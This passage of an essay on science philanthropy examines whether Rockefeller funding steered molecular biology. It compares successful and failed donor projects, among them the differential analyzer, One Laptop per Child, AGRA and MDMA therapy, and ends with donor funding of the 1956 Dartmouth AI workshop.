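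Some support evidently continued, because Weaver counted about $90 million in grants for experimental biology between 1932 and his retirement in 1959. But much richer funders had arrived after his first nearly twenty years, and the foundation had lost its special position. Pnina Abir-Am's *The Rockefeller Foundation and the Post-WW2 Transnational Ecology of Science Policy* (2010) contrasts the foundation's "solitary splendor" between the wars with its "me too" agenda in the 1950s.

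### What fifteen laureates out of eighteen can show

Gilliam's main evidence for Weaver's success is a count of Nobel Prizes. The count comes from the geneticist George Beadle, who in the late 1960s identified 18 laureates from 1954 to 1965 who had worked on some aspect of molecular biology. Fifteen of them had received help from the Rockefeller Foundation, on average more than nineteen years before the prize.

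How impressive this is depends on what share of the field's leading scientists the foundation funded. Laureates with Rockefeller money outnumber those without it by 5 to 1. If the foundation had funded four out of every five leading scientists in the field, funded scientists would already have outnumbered the others by 4 to 1. A funded scientist would then have been only 1.25 times as likely to win as an unfunded one (5 divided by 4). The table repeats this calculation for smaller shares. Its last column treats the laureates as independent draws from a large pool of leading scientists.

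| Share of leading scientists funded | Funded laureates expected by chance | How much likelier a funded scientist was to win | Chance of 15 or more by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 | 20 times | 1 in 70 million |
| 50% | 9 | 5 times | 1 in 265 |
| 80% | 14.4 | 1.25 times | 1 in 2 |

Nobody seems to have measured the share, but it was probably high. Rees says that the division's $2 million a year was a large percentage of all the research money available in the United States in 1932. García Deister cites the historian Susan Wright's finding that private foundations were the main funders of biological research in America and allied countries until 1945. The division's policy was to pick "leading men and institutions" within its chosen fields. If the share was between 60 and 80 percent, funded scientists were between 1.25 and 3.3 times as likely to win as unfunded ones. That would be a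 good record, but much less remarkable than 15 out of 18 sounds.

The result also depends on who counts as a molecular biologist. Beadle, who was a laureate and a Rockefeller grantee, drew up the list after the field had become famous. If a different definition had added three laureates without Rockefeller money, the ratio of funded to unfunded laureates would drop from 5 to 1 to 2.5 to 1. If 80 percent of the field was funded, Weaver's scientists would then have been less likely than the rest to become laureates.

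Most of the nineteen-year gap that Weaver thought significant follows from the dates. The middle of the programme was 1942 and the middle of the prize period was 1959 or 1960, so grants spread evenly over the programme would have come, on average, about seventeen and a half years before the prizes. The gap does show that the foundation was not just paying people who had already won these prizes, but it often backed scientists whose talent was already recognised. Of the grantees in Kohler's typical examples, Krogh, Bohr and Svedberg had won Nobel Prizes in the 1920s, and Urey won his in 1934, the year of the grant. Linus Pauling, one of the later laureates, had received Rockefeller money in 1930, before Weaver arrived. The foundation also paid for the biochemist Otto Warburg's institute that year, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Rockefeller's Other Pipeline*, and Warburg won the prize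 in 1931.

Even a very high success rate could mean that Weaver was good at spotting people who would have done the same work without him. Showing that he changed what they did requires evidence about individual careers. Max Delbrück, a German physicist who became one of the founders of molecular biology, had Rockefeller support from 1937 until the mid-1940s. In a 1967 thank-you letter, he told Weaver that without it he would "hardly have been able" to make his contributions to biology. Such a letter is not neutral evidence, but Delbrück did change both his country and his subject. His closest ally, Salvador Luria, came from Italy by way of a Guggenheim fellowship, so Rockefeller was not the only foundation paying for such moves.

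In 1936 Weaver admitted that a considerable part of his spending had increased the amount of research without significantly changing its nature. He named the Copenhagen group and six other scientists, including Pauling and the British crystallographer William Astbury, as examples of a deeper influence. He had funded at least 39 projects by then, so he was claiming to have changed the direction of fewer than one in five. The programme was only three years old, and this share may have risen later, but it is a better measure of steering than the Nobel count.

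### What the historians disagree about

Kohler thinks Weaver created the job of science manager, someone who sets priorities for whole fields but leaves the research to the scientists, and that he changed the direction of biochemistry. Few of the grantees in "biochemistry-biophysics" were biochemists in the usual sense, and the field's older American leaders were conspicuously absent. The money went to chemists, physicists, physiologists and mathematicians. By the late 1930s a new generation of biochemists knew how to use isotopes and the ultracentrifuge, and many of them had come through the Rockefeller programme.

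In a later book (1991), quoted by García Deister, Kohler wrote that Weaver cared less about solving particular problems than about helping people who worked across disciplines. If so, Weaver was mainly promoting a way of working and let his grantees decide what to use it on.

Abir-Am doubts that any of this explains the rise of the discipline in the 1960s. She called the foundation's policy a "colonisation" of biology by physics, which brought in physicists' authority along with their tools. The Second World War then changed who paid for science. Governments mobilised researchers for military purposes, and university research became tied to government aims. Abir-Am thinks the discipline grew out of this new distribution of power and knowledge.

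Another of Abir-Am's critics, John Fuerst, agreed with Yoxen that physics had given biology tools and had also defined which problems molecular biologists would study. Abir-Am answered that both had confused the foundation's philosophy with its practice. Its officers may have believed that physics could explain life, but in her view they did not turn this belief into a grant-making policy.

Kohler and Abir-Am partly describe different periods. Kohler's evidence is about laboratories in the 1930s, where Rockefeller money paid for instruments and for the people who learned to use them. A discipline also needs permanent jobs, departments and institutes, which Weaver declined to fund for biophysics. Rheinberger reports that European governments began founding institutes of molecular biology after about 1960, when the field had become too visible to ignore. Watson and Crick worked in Cambridge,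 where the main group in the field was a unit of the Medical Research Council, a British government body.

Abir-Am is probably right that the foundation did not build the discipline. But the governments were expanding something that already existed, and their new institutes used methods that Rockefeller grants had helped to develop. Without Weaver, these methods would probably have reached biology more slowly, through other foundations or through wartime and post-war research. It is harder to say whether the field would have looked different in the end, and neither side has much evidence.

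### Science for social control

The foundation had hoped for more than better biochemistry. In a February 1934 report to the trustees, Weaver asked whether genetics could help to "breed, in the future, superior men" and whether science could bring sex under rational control. He presented the programme as part of a new science of man that would help people manage the powers physics and chemistry had given them.

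Lily Kay, a historian of science at MIT, put these aims at the centre of her book *The Molecular Vision of Life*. After a hostile review, Kay (1993) restated her argument in a letter to Caltech's magazine. She wrote that the foundation had pursued social control quite openly and had not manipulated the scientists. Pauling, Delbrück, Beadle and others at Caltech "used" the foundation as much as it used them, she argued, and often told its officers how to plan. In her account, patrons and researchers produced the field together, helped by a shared outlook that they did not need to spell out.

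The reviewer, Robert Sinsheimer, had taught biophysics at Caltech for twenty years. He replied in Engineering & Science that the structure of nature determines the course of science, and that talented people set its pace. On this view, molecular biology appeared when it did because X-ray diffraction, electron microscopes, isotopes and ultracentrifuges had made it possible, and foundations and their social agendas had very little to do with it.

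Sinsheimer makes a good case that the field would have come sooner or later. He is less convincing when he argues that the foundation was irrelevant, because it had paid for some of the tools on his list. Kohler notes that Rockefeller money paid to build several of the first ultracentrifuges in the United States. A biologist who thought only about the science could still be using an instrument that was in the laboratory because of Weaver's priorities.

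Kay's argument fits the beginning of the programme better than its later years. In the early 1930s Weaver's plans overlapped heavily with those of the medical division, which was developing psychiatry. Kohler thinks this link to human problems protected the natural sciences from trustees who wanted practical results. Weaver talked less about usefulness after 1934. In 1937 Fosdick moved research on hormones, nutrition and sex to the medical division. Weaver was rather relieved, and used the freedom to ask for more organic chemistry.

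The donors had been promised a science that would make human behaviour more rational, but the programme they approved became known for studies of proteins and genes. A donor's aims can help decide which field gets money and still have little effect on what the field becomes.

### What it takes to move scientists

In 1984, the foundation tried a similar approach on a single crop, rice. Rice feeds a large part of the world, but plant biologists knew less about it than about other staples. They had no DNA markers or genetic map for rice, and no proof that they could add new genes to it. The Rockefeller Archive Center says that the foundation made grants to strong laboratories, including some that were reluctant to take up rice. Scientists had a DNA map by 1988 and had genetically transformed the plant by 1990. By the time the programme closed in 2000, more than 700 scientists from about 30 countries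 had taken part, and rice had become the model for research on cereal genes.

The rice work is better evidence of a change of topic than the Nobel count, because some of the laboratories had to be persuaded to study rice. But rice has the smallest genome of the major cereals, which made it the cheapest to map, so geneticists would probably have settled on it eventually. The foundation may have brought that choice forward by years rather than changed the field's direction.

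*The Elasticity of Science* (2020), by Kyle Myers of Harvard Business School, measures more generally how hard it is to get scientists to change direction. Myers studied cases in which the NIH set money aside for topics it had chosen, comparing each topic with scientists' earlier work and checking who applied. Scientists mostly applied for grants on topics close to what they already studied, and getting one to change direction even slightly took a large amount of expected funding. However, the scientists who pursued these targeted grants tended to be more productive, possibly by enough to cover the extra cost.

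If switching is this expensive, grants of $6,700 may have worked partly because Weaver seldom asked scientists to abandon what they knew. A physicist could use the same instrument to study proteins, and a chemist could keep making compounds but choose ones that mattered to cells. The comparison with the scientists Myers studied is loose, because scientists in the 1930s had far fewer places to apply for money.

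Another approach is to fund people for a long time and let them choose the topic. Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso tested this in *Incentives and Creativity* (2011). They studied 73 biologists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large research charity, had appointed in the mid-1990s. The institute supports its scientists for at least five years, encourages them to take risks and is lenient at the first renewal. The comparison group was 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and worked mainly on ordinary NIH grants, which are shorter and tied to a specified project.

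After their appointment, the Hughes scientists published 39 percent more papers than expected based on the comparison group, and 96 percent more papers that ranked in the top 1 percent by citations. They also had more flops and moved into newer topics. The study adjusts for differences in the two groups' earlier records, but the Hughes institute may have noticed promise that those records don't show. It also gave its scientists more money, so the results can't be attributed to the length of the support alone.

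For *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), Myers and Wei Yang Tham asked a large sample of American academics how hypothetical grants of random size and length would affect their research. Longer grants made professors more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure, and most of the effects were small. Myers and Tham conclude that a grant's design has more influence on who applies than on what the winners then do. Answers about hypothetical grants are weaker evidence than real careers, but the conclusion fits Weaver's habit of searching for the right people.

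Most donors do not search this widely. Fiona Murray of MIT estimated in *Evaluating the Role of Science Philanthropy in American Research Universities* (2013) that gifts provided more than $4 billion a year for university research, or about $7 billion with income from endowments. Philanthropy supplied nearly 30 percent of research funding at the leading universities. Murray found few signs that donors were filling gaps left by the government. Their money tended to go to rich universities and to subjects, especially medical research, that already had a great deal of federal support.

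*Mapping Philanthropic Support of Science* (2024), by Louis Shekhtman, Alexander Gates and Albert-László Barabási, covers many more donors. It uses the tax forms of 685,397 American nonprofits to trace nearly a million grants to universities and research institutions. Donors tended to give locally and usually kept supporting the same institutions. The grants' total value was comparable to federal research funding, but it includes gifts to higher education that have little to do with research. Local loyalty is a sensible reason to endow a scholarship, so these patterns may partly reflect donors who never meant to influence science.

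## Attempts that failed, and what separates them from the successes

Warren Weaver also funded a failure. While he was supporting molecular biology, he paid for a mechanical computer at MIT that digital machines made obsolete within a few years. Three later projects also fell well short of their donors' aims. One Laptop per Child tried to improve schooling in poor countries with cheap computers, the Alliance for a Green Revolution in Africa tried to repeat Asia's gains in crop harvests, and a charity tried to turn the drug MDMA into a treatment for trauma. If the six candidate conditions explain success, these four projects should have lacked some of them.

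### The Rockefeller Differential Analyzer

The MIT engineer Vannevar Bush completed his first differential analyzer in 1931, at a cost to MIT of about $25,000. It was an analogue computer, so it represented a number by how far a shaft had turned, whereas a digital computer uses separate digits. Owens (1986) explains in *Vannevar Bush and the Differential Analyzer* that its main part was a variable gear in which a wheel rested against a turning disc. The farther the wheel sat from the disc's centre, the faster it turned. If the disc turned by a small amount dx while the wheel was at distance y, the wheel turned in proportion to y × dx, so over a run its rotation added up to the integral ∫ y dx. Engineers could link several of these gears to solve equations about changing quantities, such as the current in a power line.

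Preparing the machine for a difficult problem could take days, and one study of cosmic rays occupied five staff members and eighteen students for thirty weeks. Bush wanted a more precise machine that would switch between problems automatically, like a telephone exchange. He also wanted it to make MIT the place where scientists everywhere sent their equations. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $10,000 in 1935 to design the machine and $85,000 in 1936 to build it. The Carnegie Corporation, another foundation, added $45,000 in 1939 for a centre to house it. The Computer History Museum's *Rockefeller Differential Analyzer* puts Rockefeller's total at $230,500, which probably includes $100,000 that the foundation gave after the war to study electronic computers.

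Automatic switching turned out to be what engineers would now call a software problem, and Bush's team had no experience with those. Bush then left for a job in Washington. The team first demonstrated the machine in December 1941, two and a half years late and still incomplete. During the war, the machine calculated firing tables and the shapes of radar antennas, and Owens considers it the most important computer in the United States at the war's end.

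In 1950 the centre's director told Weaver that the analyzer was "essentially obsolete". Its moving parts limited its speed, and electronic digital computers had no such limit. The Navy was also paying for one in another MIT laboratory. In 1945–46 alone it gave that project, later called Whirlwind, $875,000, about ten times Rockefeller's construction grant. Halfway through the foundation's study of electronic computers, MIT's president returned the $50,000 MIT had spent on the study because he thought it "foolish" to use foundation money for what the Navy was already doing on a much larger scale.

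Weaver's choice was reasonable at the time. According to *A Chronology of Analogue Computing*, analogue machines dominated automatic computing between 1920 and 1940. But at the end of 1936 Bush himself started work on a fast arithmetical machine, the digital kind that later won out, and by 1939 his group was making counting circuits from vacuum tubes. He had told Weaver about this kind of equipment in October 1938. Gilliam is right that Weaver saw the promise of computing early, but the foundation had paid for one particular machine. A grant for general computing research would have let Bush's group move its Rockefeller money to the digital project.

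The grant does not seem to have steered computing. Bush's earlier analyzer, which MIT had paid for, had more influence. The Army and the University of Pennsylvania used copies of it to calculate artillery tables and found the machines too slow, which the Computer History Museum says inspired the university's work on ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers. Bush went on to direct American wartime research, and MIT Technology Review reports that he refused to fund early digital projects.

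### One Laptop per Child

Nicholas Negroponte, a founder of the MIT Media Lab, presented his plan for a $100 laptop in 2005. He wanted to give one to every child in poor countries, on the theory that children with their own computers would largely teach themselves. Companies such as Google and AMD gave about $2 million each towards the design, and governments were supposed to buy the laptops. When production began in 2007, each one cost nearly $200, so a government that wanted 500,000 of them would have to spend almost $100 million.

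Governments bought the laptops anyway, and VoxDev's *One Laptop Per Child* reports that the programme ran in more than 40 countries. Peru tested it by choosing at random which rural primary schools received laptops first. After 15 months, children in those schools had learned no more than other children, and enrolment was no higher.

Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2025), in *Laptops in the long run*, followed 531 schools for ten years in case the benefits took longer to appear. They found no significant effect on academic performance. Pupils from the laptop schools were no more likely to finish secondary school or go to university, and some evidence suggested that they moved up through the grades more slowly. They became better at using computers, but this did not improve their cognitive skills.

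Cueto and colleagues suggest that teachers needed more help. The teachers received some training, but their own digital skills did not improve and they made little use of the laptops in class. The Cato Institute's *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* adds that technology that has raised results in other developing countries has often come with extra teaching time and guided lessons. The missed price target is therefore a poor explanation of the failure, because although a $100 laptop would have reached more children, there is no reason to think they would have learned more.

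If One Laptop per Child affected the wider industry, it most likely hastened cheap laptops by a year or two, though Negroponte's supporters often credit it with cheap laptops in general. The Taiwanese company ASUS started selling a small, inexpensive laptop in the autumn of 2007, just as the project's own machine went into production, and other manufacturers soon followed. The publicity around the $100 laptop may well have shown them there was a market. But screens and memory were getting cheaper every year, so somebody would probably have built such a machine soon anyway.

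### The Alliance for a Green Revolution in Africa

The Rockefeller Foundation returned to crops in September 2006, when it and the Gates Foundation set up the Alliance for a Green Revolution in Africa (AGRA). Gates gave $100 million and Rockefeller $50 million. The Gates Foundation's *Bill & Melinda Gates, Rockefeller Foundations Form Alliance* (2006) presented it as a continuation of Borlaug's work. About $43 million was for breeding 100 new crop varieties in five years, and $37 million was for training and financing at least 10,000 small dealers in seed and fertiliser. The rest would pay for training scientists, distributing seed and running the programme.

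AGRA later promised to double the yields and incomes of 30 million small farming households by 2020 and to halve food insecurity. An older version of the goal, which DW found in internet archives, was to double the earnings of 20 million farmers. AGRA removed the goal from its website in 2020.

The target was far too ambitious. Doubling yields between 2006 and 2020 would have required growth of about 5 percent a year. Gollin and colleagues estimate that the original Green Revolution's cereal varieties raised annual yield growth by about 1.3 percentage points. Staple yields in AGRA's countries were already growing by about 1.3 percent a year, so with an equally successful programme they would have risen by about 43 percent in 14 years.

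In *Requiem for Africa's Green Revolution*, Wise (2026) compared harvests in AGRA's 13 main countries in 2004–06 and 2022–24. Over those 18 years, maize yields rose by 40 percent and millet yields fell by 17 percent. Yields of staple crops as a whole rose by 25 percent, or 1.2 percent a year, slightly more slowly than in the twelve years before AGRA. Farmers grew much more maize, mostly because they planted 71 percent more land with it.

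Wise, whose research had support from an organisation that opposes AGRA's approach, also reports that the number of undernourished people in these countries rose by 58 percent. This is weaker evidence against AGRA than it sounds, because the number rose by 60 percent in sub-Saharan Africa as a whole, and the undernourished share of the population fell slightly in most of AGRA's countries. Wise says he does not mainly blame AGRA, since the World Bank and African governments promoted the same methods with much more money.

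National figures can't isolate AGRA's effect, but AGRA's donors paid for an evaluation that compared farmers and districts it had targeted with similar ones it had not. In *Partnership for Inclusive Agricultural Transformation in Africa, Final Evaluation*, Blair, Kimbugwe and colleagues (2021) found that AGRA's work between 2017 and 2021 raised maize yields in Nigeria, Ghana and Ethiopia, but they found no such gain in the other three countries they examined, Kenya, Tanzania and Burkina Faso. Farmers sold more maize as a result only in Burkina Faso. The evaluators concluded that AGRA had missed its goal of raising incomes and food security for the 9 million farmers it meant to help directly. Devex's *AGRA has failed to improve Africa's food security, report finds* quotes AGRA's management as calling the findings "an expected outcome".

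A later evaluation had similar results. Turianky and Froeling (2025), in *AGRA Village-Based Advisors Evaluation*, surveyed 6,777 farmers in Kenya, Mozambique and Nigeria, some of whom had learned new methods from local farmers AGRA had recruited as advisers. Those with an adviser farmed more land and produced more, but not more per hectare. In Mozambique their households also had considerably higher incomes.

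Blair and colleagues blame the mixed results partly on low spending. The grants for farmers' services came to about $10 per farmer over the whole period. Many farmers could not get credit to buy seed and fertiliser, or find a buyer for a larger crop.

Other causes were visible from the start. One day after the foundations announced AGRA, the Center for Global Development's *Gates and Rockefeller Invest in a Green Revolution for Africa* (2006) warned that the science would be harder than in Asia. Africa had dozens of important crops and hundreds of local climates, so no single wheat or rice variety could succeed on millions of hectares. Cheap world grain, partly a result of the first Green Revolution, also gave farmers less reason to grow more. African governments were under less political pressure to produce their own food than India's had been.

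Blair and colleagues do credit AGRA with helping governments reform their seed laws, especially in Rwanda, Ghana and Nigeria, and with increasing the supply of certified seed. AGRA may also have helped shift land from millet to maize, which Wise regrets because millet is more nutritious and survives drought better. But governments probably contributed more to that shift, because they were subsidising seed and fertiliser on a much larger scale, by one estimate with more than $1 billion a year.

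AGRA dropped "Green Revolution" from its name in 2022. The Gates Foundation gave it another $200 million that year, though the Rockefeller Foundation has stopped funding its core work. By 2024 AGRA's annual budget had passed $120 million, its highest ever, but much of the money was for other purposes such as youth employment. A company that had missed its targets by so much would have had trouble raising new capital.

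### MDMA therapy

The Multidisciplinary Association for Psychedelic Studies (MAPS), an American charity, wanted doctors to be able to treat post-traumatic stress disorder with psychotherapy and MDMA, the drug sold illegally as ecstasy. Drug companies had little interest in an old, illegal compound that would be hard to patent. MAPS set up its own company in 2014 to run the trials and apply for approval. According to the encyclopedia article *Resilient Pharmaceuticals*, MAPS raised $140 million for this and still fell short. That is about six times McCormick's gifts for the pill, which come to about $23 million in today's money.

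Early results were promising, and in 2017 the FDA gave MDMA therapy breakthrough therapy status. In August 2024 the agency refused to approve it. Clinical Trials Arena reports that the agency asked for another phase 3 trial, the large and expensive kind that normally comes last. The company, by then called Lykos, cut about 75 percent of its staff, according to AJMC's *Lykos Therapeutics Restructures After FDA Setback, Commits to Progressing MDMA Therapy* (2024).

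Patients in these trials can usually tell whether they have taken MDMA, and hope alone can make people feel better. Suppose that believing they had the drug improves patients' scores by 8 points, and that 90 percent of those on MDMA believe it but only 20 percent of those on a placebo do. MDMA would then appear 5.6 points better than the placebo even if the drug itself did nothing.

The FDA knew about this problem long before it refused the application. In the Yale Journal on Regulation's *Psychedelics and FDA Approval*, Prachi Mehta and Melissa Wasserman argue that the agency had already pointed out many of the application's flaws, along with possible solutions. MAPS disagrees and accused the FDA of changing its advice on how to design the trials, according to Psychiatric Times' *FDA Releases Complete Response Letter on Declining MDMA-Assisted Therapy for PTSD* (2025). If Mehta and Wasserman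 are right, the failure had more to do with how the company ran its trials than with the state of the science.

The MDMA project may still succeed. The company, now called Resilient Pharmaceuticals, applied again in the summer of 2026 without a new phase 3 trial (HCPLive, *MDMA-Assisted Therapy NDA Resubmitted to FDA for PTSD*). The application was still under review at the beginning of November (Psychedelic Alpha, *Usona Files Psilocybin for Depression NDA as Race With Compass Tightens*, 2026).

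Other psychedelic drugs may reach patients first. The Usona Institute, a nonprofit, has applied for approval of psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, as a treatment for depression. Its for-profit competitor Compass Pathways completed its own application on 9 November (Kuntz, 2026, *NDA Submission Complete*). Both have vouchers meant to get them a decision within about two months. FDA officials have also published a plan to make psychedelic treatments available faster (Angell, 2026, *FDA Officials Lay Out Plan To Make Psychedelic Therapies Available To Patients*).

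MAPS (2026) says that the agency's latest guidance on psychedelic trials reflects approaches the charity has discussed with it for more than 20 years. MAPS has an interest in saying so, but two decades of trials and meetings probably made some difference. MAPS may have steered psychiatry towards psychedelics even if it never sells a dose of MDMA. Its share of the credit is hard to judge because psilocybin had separate backers.

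### Comparing the cases

The table compares the scores of the four failures and the three successes. A project counts as a success if its result came into wide use, whether the donor steered the work or only sped it up. The scores are judgements, and several could reasonably be different.

| Case | Neglect | Readiness | Affordable decisive step | Large adopter | Lead time | Self-sustaining use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
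| *Successes* | | | | | | |
| Contraceptive pill | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Green Revolution | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Molecular biology | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Failures* | | | | | | |
| Differential Analyzer | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| One Laptop per Child | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| AGRA | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
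| MDMA therapy | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes | Too early to tell |

**Neglect** does not separate the failures from the successes. All four failures began in areas that companies and governments had largely left alone, and molecular biology, the least neglected of the seven, succeeded. Neglect may still be necessary for success, but the table has almost no cases without it because donors rarely enter fields where others are already spending heavily. The closest case is computing at MIT after 1945, when the Navy's spending left the Rockefeller Foundation with so little to add that MIT gave money back.

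Readiness separates the successes from the failures fairly well. The pill's hormones already existed, and the breeders of wheat and rice had excellent parent plants. AGRA had no comparable parent plants for most African crops, and nobody knew how to use laptops to improve schooling. Molecular biology fits the pattern less well, since its methods were so immature that many key experiments failed in the first five years. But Weaver could wait two decades, and he didn't need any particular experiment to work.

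Comparisons within a single programme are better evidence that readiness matters, because the donor and the period are the same. The foundations' breeders produced high-yielding wheat and rice within a few years of starting on dwarf varieties. High-yielding sorghum, millet and cassava, which had been researched much less, took until the 1980s.

**An affordable decisive step** separates the successes from the failures better than any other condition that a donor could check beforehand. McCormick could pay for the pill's trials, and two foundations could pay for a rice institute. MAPS ran short of money before it had evidence that satisfied the FDA, and $10 per farmer was never likely to transform African agriculture. The laptop and the analyzer score "partly" because their donors could afford the machine but not the next step, which was helping teachers in the laptop's case and keeping up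 with the Navy in the analyzer's.

This condition overlaps with readiness, because finishing costs less when less science remains to be done. AGRA's step was expensive partly because it involved breeding so many crops for so many climates. The two may therefore be a single condition, that the remaining work is small compared with the donor's budget.

**A large adopter** helps less than the successes suggest. One Laptop per Child had dozens of governments as customers, and African governments spent far more than AGRA on the same kind of seed and fertiliser. Like the Indian government that the foundations worked with, these governments were willing to pay, but what they bought did not work well enough.

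**Lead time** mattered only where somebody could overtake the donor. AGRA had no serious competitor, and MAPS's company had ten years before its refusal, but extra time didn't solve their problems. About ten years passed between the first Rockefeller grant for the analyzer and the Navy's money. That would have been enough for the pill, which took seven years from McCormick's first cheque to approval, but Bush's team needed more than six just to demonstrate the machine. A donor should compare the lead time with how long the project is likely to take, and allow for delays.

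**Self-sustaining use** fits the cases almost perfectly, but it is nearly the definition of success. A more useful sign is whether people choose to use the result while the donor is still paying. More than 2,000 Philippine farmers came to the rice institute to collect seed, and half a million American women were taking Enovid before it was officially a contraceptive. In Peru, teachers hardly used the laptops, and Wise notes that African farmers often stop buying the recommended seed and fertiliser when the subsidies end. Donors can look for this sign only once a project has started, but they can do so before they have spent most of their money.

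### Does it help to concentrate the money?

Concentration alone does not separate the successes from the failures. McCormick and Weaver both concentrated their money, as Gilliam advises donors to do, but three of the four failures were also concentrated. One Laptop per Child had a single product, MAPS's company depended on a single drug, and Bush's team spent years on a single machine. Only AGRA spread its money widely, over 13 countries and many crops.

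A donor with many projects can survive the failure of concentrated grants. The Rockefeller Foundation's grant to build the analyzer came to about $28,000 a year for three years, out of Weaver's annual budget of $2 million, so the loss did the foundation little harm. Lykos, by contrast, lost most of its staff because MDMA was refused approval.

A more important difference may be that the successful donors committed to a goal and let their researchers try many ways of reaching it. Pincus and Chang screened at least fifteen hormones, the rice breeders made dozens of crosses, and Weaver funded projects in several disciplines. Bush, Negroponte and MAPS had each chosen the solution before the main work began. When the design of Bush's analyzer proved wrong, the Rockefeller-funded project had no alternative design.

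This suggests concentrating on one problem but not on one solution, which is close to what Gilliam recommends. That is not enough by itself, since AGRA planned to breed 100 varieties and still fell short. The explanation was also fitted to these seven cases after the fact, so it would need testing on others.

### How far seven cases can go

Seven cases are too few to establish any of this. If a condition had nothing to do with success, and each project met it or not by coin toss, it would still match the outcome in at least six of the seven cases one time in 16. With six such conditions, the chance that at least one would match that well is about one in three. The overlap between readiness and affordability weakens the evidence further, because the two count almost as one piece of evidence.

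Neither the failures nor the successes are a random sample. People know about these failures because they were large, well publicised or well studied. Most failed grants probably end quietly, with a few papers and no randomised trial. If many of those projects also had ready science and an affordable next step, these conditions would predict success much less well than the table suggests. A proper test would require a list of comparable grants drawn up before their results were known, and nobody has made one.

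Knowing the outcome also affects how we score an attempt. If the FDA had approved MDMA in 2024, most people would now say that the science had been ready and that $140 million had been enough. In 1941 MIT's president expected the analyzer to be "one of the great scientific instruments of modern times". Nine years later the director of its centre called the whole programme a burden on MIT.

Expert opinion at the time did not reliably predict which projects would succeed. The Center for Global Development was right in its warning about AGRA, although it also reported Borlaug's view that the task was not impossible. But Searle's executives saw no market for the pill, USAID turned down the rice institute, and eminent scientists doubted Weaver's programme. A donor who avoided every project that experts doubted would have missed all three successes. Specific warnings seem to be the most useful.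 Searle and USAID objected mainly on market and political grounds, whereas the Center identified a technical obstacle in Africa, the number of crops and climates, that more money or courage would not quickly remove.

The best evidence on the successes in the table suggests that McCormick brought the pill forward by a few years and that the foundations brought dwarf wheat and rice forward by perhaps ten. A donor who wants to steer technology and looks for ready science and a cheap final step may therefore often fund projects that work, but mostly hasten technologies that were already on their way.

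## Donor money in the history of AI

Donors have supported AI research since the field was named. Admirers credit the Rockefeller Foundation with founding the field in 1956, and a little-known Californian foundation with saving neural network research in the 1980s. Donors also funded OpenAI for its first four years. In each case, governments or companies were soon spending far more, so it is easy to overstate the donors' influence.

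### The Dartmouth workshop

In 1955 John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth College, asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for about ten researchers to spend a summer working on machines that could reason, learn and use language. His proposal contains the first known use of the term "artificial intelligence". Philanthropy Roundtable, which promotes private giving, says the foundation's grant "initiated a vast and valuable new area of knowledge".

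Warren Weaver had little to do with the grant, although Gilliam connects him with it. McCarthy approached Weaver first, and the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) reports that Weaver and his colleague Robert Morison, who directed biological and medical research, were sceptical. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, Weaver left the decision to Morison. The grant is therefore weak evidence that Weaver had good judgement about computing.

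Morison told McCarthy to invite a wider range of people. Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories, who had written a book with Weaver, helped by putting his name to the proposal. The National Research Council thinks the foundation would not have given McCarthy the same attention without Shannon. The proposed budget was $13,500 for two months, but Morison offered $7,500 for five weeks, calling it "a modest gamble" on a field that was still hard to grasp. IBM and Bell Laboratories paid for their own researchers.

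McCarthy later complained that the foundation had not given nearly enough. Yet in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), he wrote that he didn't believe the group had spent all of the $7,500. He made both statements from memory, and he misremembered the request as $15,000. The timing may have mattered more than the amount, because the money came in December, when most of the people he wanted already had summer plans.

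The Dartmouth workshop ran for about eight weeks, but only John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and Ray Solomonoff stayed throughout. *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*, by Solomonoff's widow, Grace, reconstructs the summer from participants' notes. Three to eight people came on a typical day. In August McCarthy asked the others about working together on chess. Minsky was strongly against it, several others were lukewarm, and the group never found a joint project. McCarthy recalled that people already working on AI mostly carried on as before, and that the others did not take it up.

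John McCarthy thought the main result of the Dartmouth workshop was the name "artificial intelligence". When he and Minsky asked MIT for an AI laboratory a year or two later, MIT was enthusiastic and gave them a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine. A recognised name probably helped them get this, but the research would have continued under another one. *Conjoined Twins*, in Communications of the ACM, describes AI as a brand that took in several existing lines of work, and notes that British researchers used a rival label, the mechanisation of thought processes.

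A better argument that the grant steered AI is based on the kind of AI researchers pursued afterwards. In the 1950s some researchers wanted to build neural networks, which learn by adjusting the connections between simple units loosely modelled on nerve cells. Others preferred symbolic AI, in which a program manipulates symbols according to rules, as in a logical proof. Minsky arrived at Dartmouth interested in neural networks, but later said that Ray Solomonoff's ideas about symbols "completely replaced" his older approach. In 1969 he and Seymour Papert published a book on the limits of simple neural networks, which helped turn researchers away from them.

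However, Minsky and Solomonoff were already close friends, so they would probably have had these conversations anyway. The most influential symbolic program, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's Logic Theorist, did not depend on the workshop either. Newell and Simon had largely worked it out beforehand with Air Force money that came through the RAND Corporation, a think tank. Another donor, the Ford Foundation, may have a slightly better claim to credit because it was a major funder of the business school where Simon worked, although the military paid for most of the AI research itself.

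The Rockefeller Foundation did not set out to favour symbolic AI over neural networks. In the 1940s it supported Norbert Wiener's work on cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which included early research on neural networks. John McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence" partly to keep his field separate from Wiener's.

Government funding soon far exceeded the foundation's grant. From 1962 the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), paid for most American AI research. At MIT, about a third of one project's $2.3 million annual budget went to AI, roughly the equivalent of a hundred Dartmouth grants every year. Newell said that support on ARPA's scale "had not been in our wildest imaginings". The Rockefeller Archive Center calls the Dartmouth workshop the high point of the foundation's funding for computer science. Donors paid for the workshop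 that gave the field its name, but they had very little say in what researchers built in the laboratories the government funded a few years later.

### Neural networks when few people wanted them

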